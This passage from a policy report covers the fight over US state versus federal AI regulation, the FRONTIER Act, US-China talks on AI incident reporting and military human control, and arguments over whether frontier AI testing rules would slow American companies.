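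The American state laws have survived several attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An order can't repeal a state law, but pressure from Washington can stop a new one from passing. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

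The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead set a national minimum and let states such as California require more.

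### Talks between the United States and China

Neither country can slow the other's companies by passing a law. Doing so would take a verified agreement of the kind Amodei called for in September, and none exists. Verification would require each side to know where the other's chips are and whether they are being used to train a new model. Some of this information is starting to be collected for other reasons. The American chip rule makes suppliers find out who rents large amounts of computing power, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. But these records cover third countries, not data centres in China or the United States.

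After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Bessent said the talks would also cover best practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

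The channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack if the victim were a company in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, so for now the US government might learn about an American company's accident from the Chinese government.

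The latest meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced one new commitment, according to Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he also described the agreement as applying to "major" military operations, which would exclude a great deal. Even this narrower version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers only military use and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

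The prospects for pacing are poor while Trump is president. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always stay under human control. Trump told the same summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China little reason to agree to stay behind. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

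### The case against regulation

Regulatory capture, which critics allege in the dispute over open weights, is also an objection to mandatory tests. The largest companies can most easily afford the tests, and their lawyers will help write the rules. This is a good reason to keep the tests narrow and have independent bodies design them, but a weaker argument for having no tests, because the largest companies also benefit when there are no rules. The White House accord, for example, lets six of them appoint their own auditors, which might be a form of capture even without a regulator.

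One objection to regulation is that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The effect on that lead depends on the rule. If a safety test delayed each release by a month, but the company could train its next model in the meantime, a lead of six to 12 months would shrink by one month and no further. An indefinite pause that applied only to American companies would eliminate the lead. The objection is therefore strong against such a pause but weak against audits or incident reports, which cause little delay. People who raise it usually support export controls, which are also a form of regulation.

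Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a conference in Washington on 1 December that inconsistent state laws burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. He gave the example of states that require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict its use of the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association assumed rather than measured.

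The complaint is fair about laws on chatbots and age checks, which apply to thousands of companies, but it has little to do with the laws on frontier models. California and New York reserve their main duties for frontier developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year, and a start-up that adapts somebody else's model will not come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, thinks Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep their powers over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also opposes a proposal in Congress to freeze state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

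Amodei himself objects that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He gave this as the reason Anthropic asked only for transparency until 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding tests in four areas, but not yet for treating AI like nuclear material. But if he is right about the pace of AI, a law that waits for clear evidence will take effect only after AI has changed beyond recognition.
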